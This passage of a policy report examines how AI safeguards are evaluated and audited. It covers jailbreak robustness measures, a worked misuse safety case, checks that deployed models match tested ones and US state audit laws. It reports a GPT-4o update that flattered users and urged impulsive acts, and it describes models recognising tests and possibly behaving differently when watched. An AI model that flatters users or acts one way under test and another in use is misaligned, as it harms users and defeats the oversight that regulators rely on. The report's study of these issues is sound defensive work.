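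Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, but that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. In July, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reported a test of influence campaigns on both a helpful-only version and the finished model. The helpful-only version fell well short of running a campaign by itself, and the finished model refused the tasks. In this case, the pre-mitigation result is more reassuring than the refusals because it would still hold after a jailbreak.

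OpenAI described internal and external jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra, and retesting with jailbreaks from earlier rounds. It also published a refusal rate for cyber requests, but this rate is less informative than it looks.

### Why a pass rate misleads

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The product's classifiers and account checks should lower that figure, though attackers also learn from failed attempts, which should raise it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time.

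Random sampling doesn't imitate an attacker's search for weak points. A test of 3,000 random requests with no failures would therefore be poor evidence of how well the safeguards hold up against an attacker, even though the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.1%.

Failures also spread, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, can post it online. Thousands of people who had almost no chance of getting an answer the day before may then get most of the answers they want, even though the pass rate on the old test questions would not change.

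### Measuring the effort it takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older one using a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours to develop a new attack that worked on the newer one. A novice would probably need far longer.

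Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026, the institute's red team, which Davies leads, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Cyber safeguards may have been catching up with biological ones, but the figures are hard to compare because the models and attacks differed.

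More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures a model's robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI's researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and calculated the cost for an attacker with the same tools. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.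 The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that one would probably cost more than $14,200, if this method could find one at all.

This is consistent with the British result, because FAR.AI's tools automatically combined known kinds of attack, whereas the institute's experts can invent new ones. FAR.AI's researchers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models when they added expertise. The $14,200 is therefore the cost of one kind of search, and a good human attacker might spend less.

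The time and cost of a successful attack do not measure how much it yields. A jailbreak that extracts one recipe matters less than one that gets the model to answer questions across a whole subject, and an answer may be wrong or useless to a novice even though the model complied. Testers therefore need specialists to grade the answers, ideally by comparing them with those the model would have given without safeguards.

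Every safeguard fails eventually, so how quickly the developer detects and fixes the failure also matters. An inspector could measure this by having an authorised tester use a newly discovered jailbreak on the live product, then recording when the developer noticed, when it blocked the attack and whether a slightly altered version still worked.

The remaining figure is the false refusal rate, which matters because a developer can make safeguards more robust by also refusing legitimate work. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42% earlier, with little change in the measures of robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers never triggered on it. OpenAI claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. If both companies are right, the trade-off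 between robustness and false refusals is weaker than developers sometimes suggest, and a regulator can reasonably ask for improvement on both.

### A safety case, worked through

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, and to list the safeguards. They should then gather evidence, with third parties producing or reviewing it, and plan regular retests. They should decide whether all this is sufficient only after these steps. A safety case sets out the decision so that outsiders can criticise it.

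If a model can't help with an attack, its developer can use the pre-mitigation test alone to argue that the model is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this an inability safety case. For a more capable model, the argument has to rest on the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical developer.

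The assistant must not raise the expected harm from a given kind of attack above a threshold, *T*. The attackers are novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans, and rewards anyone who reports a jailbreak.

Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how many answers each member obtains and how long it takes. It pays a bonus for success, and members must not own shares in the company, because shareholders would gain if the model passed. When the system would have banned a member's account, the developer lets the member continue and adds time to their score. A separate team determines how long a ban would actually delay someone. Developers can also test the safeguards together, since components that work in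 isolation can fail in combination, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Next comes the residual risk. Suppose novices make *a* attempts a year, each success does damage *D*, *f*(*t*) describes how much time they are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The expected annual harm is then

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* for a world without its assistant and for one with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds. In this calculation, safeguards work only by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice could get certain answers from the unprotected model in 10 days, and the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards would take another 20 days. The novice would then have the same chance of success after 30 days with the protected model as after 10 days with the unprotected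 one.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They are based on ten attempts a year, half by people who give up after 30 days and half by people who give up after 90. The table shows successful attacks instead of damage to keep the units simple.

| | Success rate, 30 days | Success rate, 90 days | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.025 | – |
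| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Safeguards triple the time needed | 0.1% | 1% | 0.055 | 0.03 |
| Safeguards only double it | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.105 | 0.08 |

Suppose the limit *T* is 0.05 additional successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If the red team finds that the safeguards triple the time an attacker needs, the developer may release the model. But if real attackers are better than the red team and the safeguards only double their time, the release exceeds the limit. The case therefore depends heavily on the quality of the red team.

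Monitoring after release can reverse the conclusion. The developer keeps paying the red team, watches public forums and buys jailbreaks on the black market. If a universal jailbreak appears and the developer can't repair the safeguards, the added risk in the example will climb towards 0.225, more than four times the limit. The rise will be gradual because attackers still need weeks to use the answers. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, which also used illustrative settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The developer in that simulation has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

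Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The number of attempts and the chances of success come largely from expert judgement, and there are few real attacks to check them against. The argument also works much better for slow projects, such as making a pathogen, than for fast ones. If someone can get a working exploit and use it the same day, a month is far too long. The case also assumes that the AI model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which evaluation awareness could undermine.

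The formula also has no term for false refusals. This matters for a regulator because a product that refused every request would have an excellent safety case.

### Which number could a law fix?

The EU's Code of Practice requires safeguards to be robust but lets each company choose its own limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses what to measure and where to set the threshold for a given level of risk.

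A legislature would gain little for now by writing *T* into a statute. Two honest teams of experts could disagree about whether the same model exceeds it, and a court would have no good way to choose between them. *T* is still the obvious candidate because it expresses what the public cares about. How many additional attacks a society will tolerate is a political question, and a company that profits from the release shouldn't decide it.

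A minimum number of expert hours is easier to observe, but a single test is very noisy. Suppose a law required safeguards to survive 10 hours of attack by a government team, and the time to the first successful attack followed an exponential distribution. Safeguards that last 20 hours on average would fail 39% of the time, while safeguards that last only 5 hours on average would pass 14% of the time. Testing with several independent teams would reduce the error if the government could find enough experts. The 10-hour figure would also need frequent revision, because new attack tools would change how demanding the test is.

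A minimum standard based on known attacks looks more promising. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards covers kinds of attack that at least one developer already defends against in a product on sale. If a model fails, it has a weakness that another developer has fixed, which is strong evidence that its own developer has been neglectful. FAR.AI stresses that a model can pass and still be insecure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement.

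A legislature could go further and make such a floor a condition of sale, but it should have a public body adopt and revise the floor. A non-profit doesn't answer to voters, and a list fixed in statute would soon be out of date. Developers could fairly object that jailbreaks differ in severity, so the body's scoring would have to reflect what each one gets the model to do.

Legislators could set the repair deadline themselves. For example, a rule might give a developer 48 hours to block a confirmed universal jailbreak for biological weapons or suspend the affected feature. An inspector could check compliance by examining timestamps and retesting the jailbreak. The rule would also need to limit false refusals, as China's standard does, because otherwise the easiest repair would be to block all questions about biology.

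### After the weights are published

Most of these figures lose their meaning once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair users' copies. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Open-weight models also fail two requirements of the worked safety case, that the safeguards stay in place and that the developer can correct the deployment within a month.

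The decision then has to depend on the pre-mitigation test. A law could require the tester to assume that the safeguards are gone and to spend a fixed budget on retraining the model to restore anything the developer had tried to remove. The threshold would apply to what the model could do afterwards. Filtering the training data could help a model pass. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against further training, which is a reason to include retraining in the test.

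Such a limit may achieve only a short delay. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, and a law in one country won't stop a developer in another from publishing weights. A delay still has some value. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use a new capability before it becomes cheap for attackers. A few months may be enough to fix software flaws that the new models can find, but they help much less against a pathogen if the vaccine needed doesn't exist yet.

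Open models also affect what the law can require of closed ones. The safety case subtracts the risk that would exist without the developer's assistant. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already free to download, that risk in the illustrative table is 0.25 instead of 0.025, and releasing another unprotected model adds no risk. Every developer could then cite the least protected model online as a reason to drop its own safeguards. A regulator could prevent this by setting the baseline at the risk from attackers who have no AI assistance, though developers would object to being held responsible for risks that others had created.

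## Checking that the deployed system behaves like the tested one

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. The emissions limit was an outcome standard, and the cars met it in the laboratory. Any outcome standard for AI has the same weakness, because a regulator learns little from a pass if the system behaves differently in use.

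### How road tests exposed the cars

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes this list from the official violation notice. The steering wheel was a clue because nobody steers a car while its wheels turn on laboratory rollers.

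The discovery came from tests meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits, according to a timeline from West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, hired the university to test three cars sold in America. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and up and down hills.

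In road tests, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. On the rollers at the state's laboratory, both cars emitted roughly half the limit or less. Cold starts could not explain the gap, because the road tests began with warm engines, which should have reduced emissions. A third car exceeded the limit only on hills. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. The university later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

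A high emissions reading on the road might, on its own, have meant a faulty car. The researchers had a much stronger case because the same cars passed in the laboratory. Their results led federal and Californian regulators to investigate (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The university's contract was worth about $69,000 (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), and in January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. But more than two years passed between the road tests and the company's admission in September 2015, and a chatbot developer might replace its model several times in that period.

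An AI system can also behave differently in deployment than it did in testing without any fraud. Its developer may update it, a company that hosts it may serve a different version, or the model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

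OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

Over the following weekend, OpenAI saw from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An inspector who tested ChatGPT on 23 April and again on 30 April would have found the old model both times and missed the update. Repeating the old tests on the updated model would not have revealed the problem either, because the update had already passed them.

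A change to the system prompt alone can change how a product behaves within minutes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a faulty update for the third.

### Finding out which model answers

Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to another company's servers and receive text back. That company can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Safety test results for the original model may not hold for the substitute.

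Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check this from the answers alone. It is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
2. She collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and as many from the API, with the same settings.
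3. She compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same character.
4. She calculates a distance between the two sets from the average number of matches.
5. She shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If hardly any shuffle produces a distance as large as the real one, the API is probably not serving the trusted model.

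If *A* is the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, *B* the average between two from the API, and *C* the average between one of each, the distance is

*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

If *A* is 12, *B* is 14 and *C* is 10, then *D* is 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77%, though it did much worse on the mildest form of quantisation. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model), through which nine companies were offering versions of Meta's Llama in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the model Meta had published, and some differed as much as a different company's model would have.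 Each audit cost less than $1. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

A detectable difference need not be harmful or dishonest, since software settings can also cause one. For a closed model, the auditor has no published copy to compare with, so she would have to save a set of answers on the day of the official safety test and use those as the reference.

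A company could evade the test by sending only some requests to a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance when only 20% of requests went to a quantised model. The company could also recognise well-known test prompts and send those to the genuine model, which is the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's software. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect partial substitution by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give. It reports success with few queries, but on mixtures that its own researchers constructed.

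Other researchers have made the checks cheap enough to run continuously. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and compared the average log probabilities. In their experiments, this detected changes as small as one step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers and costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

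These methods detect changes to the model but can miss changes to the product around it. If an operator switched off a separate output filter, the model would still respond to the prompt "x" exactly as before. An inspector would have to send a prompt that should trigger the filter to notice it was off.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it to, a capability called evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, wrote their software to do this deliberately. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information-retrieval task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and often identify their purpose.

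Models' internal activity also differs between test prompts and ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models to tell the two apart. For every model, the best classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers still made errors, and their success doesn't prove that the models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests and that the improvement followed a regular mathematical curve. The Llama models in that study had 8 and 70 billion parameters, so applying the curve to today's leading models is an extrapolation.

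Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report evaluation awareness in their own models, but they measure it differently, so a regulator can't use their figures to rank the models.

Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 10% of relevant conversations with real users but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. An inspector would measure a rate of 2%. Asking ten times as many questions would make her estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. She could search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and report those conversations separately, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Making the test conversations resemble real ones, or examining real ones, would help more.

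### Testing through ordinary accounts

The simplest remedy is to test the deployed system directly, as a road test does with a car. An inspector opens accounts as a customer would, without identifying herself, and sends the same questions used in the developer's official test. Her results show what those accounts received on those days, with every filter in place. An authority could use this method to retest an image editor after its provider announces a fix.

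An inspector who tests the deployed system through a few accounts may not see the version other users receive, because companies often try a new version on a small share of accounts. If 1% of accounts have a version with weaker safeguards, an inspector with 20 accounts has only about an 18% chance of having at least one in that group. She would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance. She should also vary the accounts' ages, countries and subscription levels, because a company may configure the product differently for each.

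The company may also work out which accounts belong to the inspector, and the model may recognise the inspector's questions. Two research designs make it harder to prepare for a check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends a random prompt and demands cryptographic proof of the computation only after the answer has arrived. *VeriLLM* (2025) also chooses what to check only after the servers have committed to their results, and the servers can't tell a check from a customer's request. Both designs verify that the right computation took place, not that the answer was safe.

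### Sampling real conversations

Examining real conversations largely avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because the model is talking to real users. OpenAI's sycophancy episode supports this approach, since two days of real use revealed a problem that pre-release tests had missed.

Giving the inspector three weeks of intimate conversation raises a privacy problem, because removing names doesn't make it anonymous. Running her own classifier on the operator's servers would be less intrusive. She would receive only the counts, plus a few excerpts for clinicians to score under strict confidentiality, but she would depend on the classifier to find the relevant conversations.

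A random sample of a few thousand conversations would probably miss a failure as rare as one in 10,000. The inspector should take most of her sample from conversations that the classifier flagged, and the rest from those it didn't, to estimate how many failures it misses. This would give a fair estimate of how the product behaves in use, provided the operator gave her access to all the conversations. It wouldn't cover conversations that the operator had deleted, or services that store none.

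### Change notices and retests

A safety test applies to one version of a system, so a regulator needs to know when the version changes. Existing rules rely on the company to judge which changes matter. China's standard requires a new assessment after an important update, and California's SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially modified model. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle changes too.

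A practical rule would require the operator to record every change to the model, system prompt, filter thresholds and request routing, and to run a short automatic test after each one. A marked shift in the results would trigger a full retest. A full retest after every change isn't practical for a model like GPT-4o, which had five major updates in less than a year. Operators sometimes need to block a new jailbreak within hours, so the rule should let them make an urgent repair first and report it the next day.

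A notice proves only that the company reported a change. The regulator could look for unreported changes by running an hourly check like that of Chauvin and colleagues. If the check detected a change and no notice arrived, the regulator would have good reason to ask for an explanation. This would not yet prove a breach, because new hardware or server software can also trigger an alert.

### Proof from hardware

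Attestation is a way to prove that a particular program ran on a computer the inspector can't see. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. When a program loads there, the system calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a key that the operator can't copy. Anyone with the program's public code can calculate its fingerprint and check that it matches the signed one.

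*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to filters for AI agents. The signed statement also covers the user's message and the agent's answer, so it shows that a specific public filter program handled that exchange. The operator can keep the rest of the agent secret. Verification caught every alteration the researchers made in trials to the filter's code, the signed statement and the answer. The protection made responses about 34% slower on average.

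Jin and colleagues stress that this does not prove safety. One of their filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe examples, so an operator could hold a valid proof for a harmful answer that the filter had missed. Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest operator can also practise getting around it. In the experiments, both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran on outside companies' servers, so the proof covered only the program that called them, and users still had to trust those companies.

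Attestation can also cover a whole model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside the protected hardware and publishing the signed results, so that users can later verify they are using the model that passed. The paper describes a prototype built with Llama 3.1. The slowdown may be acceptable, since Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output when a small model on one chip handled 64 requests at once. The larger obstacle is getting operators to adopt the technology, since few will volunteer if it could reveal that they have cut costs.

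An auditor with a copy of the model may not need special hardware. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows that very few answers to a request are possible if the operator and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The auditor can then rerun a sample of requests and check whether the answers match. For a closed model, she would have to do this inside the company.

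None of these proofs solves the problem of evaluation awareness. An exact copy of the tested model, on attested hardware, may still behave differently with real users.

### Did the classifier screen everything last month?

Suppose a law requires a chatbot operator to screen every message with a particular classifier. In December, an inspector has to confirm that the operator did so throughout November. The operator gives her a log of 299.7 million decisions.

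She first checks that the log contains what she needs for each message: a request number, the time, the classifier's version, its threshold, the score and the action taken. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) emphasises that a system should create records like these as events happen rather than reconstruct them afterwards.

The inspector then checks the log for tampering. The log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a log of this kind for a screen-sharing assistant, acknowledges that an empty log, or one with its end cut off, still passes the check. An operator with full control of the log could also rebuild the entire chain. The inspector can rule out such tampering only if the operator sent the latest fingerprint and the number of entries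 to an outside party every day in November, and it is too late to arrange this in December.

To find out whether entries are missing from the classifier's log, she needs a count from another source. Assuming the law gives her the right to see them, she obtains the records of the servers that run the model, which show 300 million answers. She matches the two lists by request number and finds about 278,000 answers with no classifier decision, all from the same 40 minutes, when the classifier had crashed and the product let messages through unscreened. A random sample of 3,000 answers would have had about a 6% chance of missing the outage. She also compares the servers' records with customers' bills, in case the records leave out some servers.

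A log entry might record a decision that the classifier never made. To test for this, the inspector picks 1,000 requests at random after the operator has handed over the log, runs the archived version of the classifier on the stored messages and compares the new scores with the logged ones. If the scores differ consistently, the operator was using another version or setting. The check works only if the operator kept the messages, so it would conflict with a privacy rule that requires operators to delete them quickly.

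She has better evidence if she sent 500 messages of her own from ordinary accounts during November. If 2% of all traffic had bypassed the classifier at random, the chance that the classifier screened all 500 would be less than one in 20,000. But if the bypass affected only one business customer's product, her messages would not have revealed it, so she also has to read the routing settings for each product.

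Better engineering would have made most of this work unnecessary. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that stores a durable receipt for each decision. If the product had needed such a receipt before sending an answer, the 278,000 unscreened answers would not have gone out. But the chatbot would have stopped responding for 40 minutes, possibly while someone was describing a plan to kill himself. Legislators who require an operator to screen every message should decide whether they prefer unscreened answers or no answers when the classifier is down, or require the operator to show a crisis line's number during the outage.

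## Independent audits of mitigations

Only the company can give an inspector access to a classifier's logs, a version of the model without safeguards, or the alerts that staff dismissed. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to give an outside auditor such access every year. California has passed laws on who may audit AI systems but doesn't yet require any developer to hire an auditor. The law in both states mainly covers whether a company complies with its legal duties, which it can do even if its safeguards don't work.

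### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It copies most of California's SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois is also the first state to require an audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in the law firm summary *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

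A large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accountancy firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

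The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which must not depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor or stop the auditor's staff from taking jobs at the company afterwards.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may make her read them on its premises, forbid her to copy or keep them, and restrict her note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that she reasonably needs both, but a company that wanted a quick audit would have some grounds to refuse.

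The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who worked on the audit, their methods and any conflicts of interest.

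Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain each type of redaction as far as it safely can. If the officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that.

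A company that skips the audit or fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work or for a company that receives a bad report, although a finding that the company broke its framework would give the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case.

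### Compliance or effectiveness

An auditor could assess whether a company did what its framework promised, or whether its mitigations reduce the risk as much as they should. The Illinois Act requires the first. It calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and that section requires a company to describe how it approaches mitigation and then follow that description. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also reads the audit as a check on compliance with the Act's framework requirements.

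If a company promised to block 95% of weapons questions but blocked 93%, an Illinois auditor who considered the shortfall material would have to record a deviation. She might well find nothing wrong at a company that promised "appropriate safeguards" and blocked 60%, although an auditor asked about effectiveness would probably rate the first company higher.

The two opinions overlap when a company promises a measured result in its framework, because the auditor must know the result to tell whether the company kept the promise. She could rerun the test or accept the company's figures. The Act leaves that choice to auditing standards, which accountants developed for other kinds of evidence. She can also consider whether a mitigation works when she assesses internal controls, since a company that never checks whether its filter works has a weak control even if it promised no particular success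 rate.

"Substantially" is also open to interpretation. If a framework promises 12 safety tests before each release and the company releases eight models in a year, it must run 96 tests. If it misses one, its compliance rate is still 99%. An auditor who only counted tests would call that substantial compliance, even if the missed test was the one for biological weapons on the company's most capable model.

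Illinois had reason to choose the narrower opinion, because no American state has set a standard for how effective a mitigation must be. To judge effectiveness, a private auditor would have to invent a standard and apply it to the client that pays its fees. A compliance audit at least uses a text that everyone can read.

A Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Anthropic has backed the bill, and OpenAI has backed a narrower version. Such evaluations would produce useful evidence even without a pass mark, because officials could compare companies' results. The four-month interval also suits the industry better than a yearly one, because a model can be obsolete before a yearly audit is finished.

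### California regulates the auditors first

Governor Newsom signed two bills on auditing on 9 September 2026. CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the bills, as saying that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". Despite the article's headline, neither law requires an AI developer to undergo an audit. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause that expressly rules out such a requirement.

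Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit is a compliance audit, like the one in Illinois: it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A team that only tries to jailbreak a model may not need to register.

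Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out what each audit report must contain:

- the scope, objectives and limitations of the audit
- the results, with supporting documentation
- remedies for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law

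The auditor gives this report to the company. The law's official summary, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), doesn't mention a duty to publish it. Illinois requires less of its auditors but makes more of their work public.

AB 1405 prohibits auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking on a client if some other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Nobody can work on an audit if they had significant responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors also can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law, as summarised, lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit is over. The state can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.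 State-licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules if they meet certain conditions, and their own board investigates complaints about them.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary higher tier. An auditor can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation, which requires expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measurements used to assess them. An audit by such an organisation comes closer to an opinion on whether mitigations work. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for systems that substantially exceed it.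 Under the final law, the agency sets criteria for auditors and convenes working groups to identify standards, but it does not have to specify how safe a model must be.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to pay for an audit that the law doesn't require. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that the system was audited to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause refers to whether an audit was performed, not to its outcome, so a company could cite an audit that it failed. The plaintiff would then want the court to see the findings, and a report that recommended a stronger filter a year before the harm would badly damage the company's case. Companies with good safeguards therefore have more to gain from an audit than companies with poor ones.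 This is a useful incentive, but the developers that most need audits may not get them.

The question is somewhat urgent because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over attacks its agents carried out. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its author's office in the California State Senate.

### Evaluators inside the company

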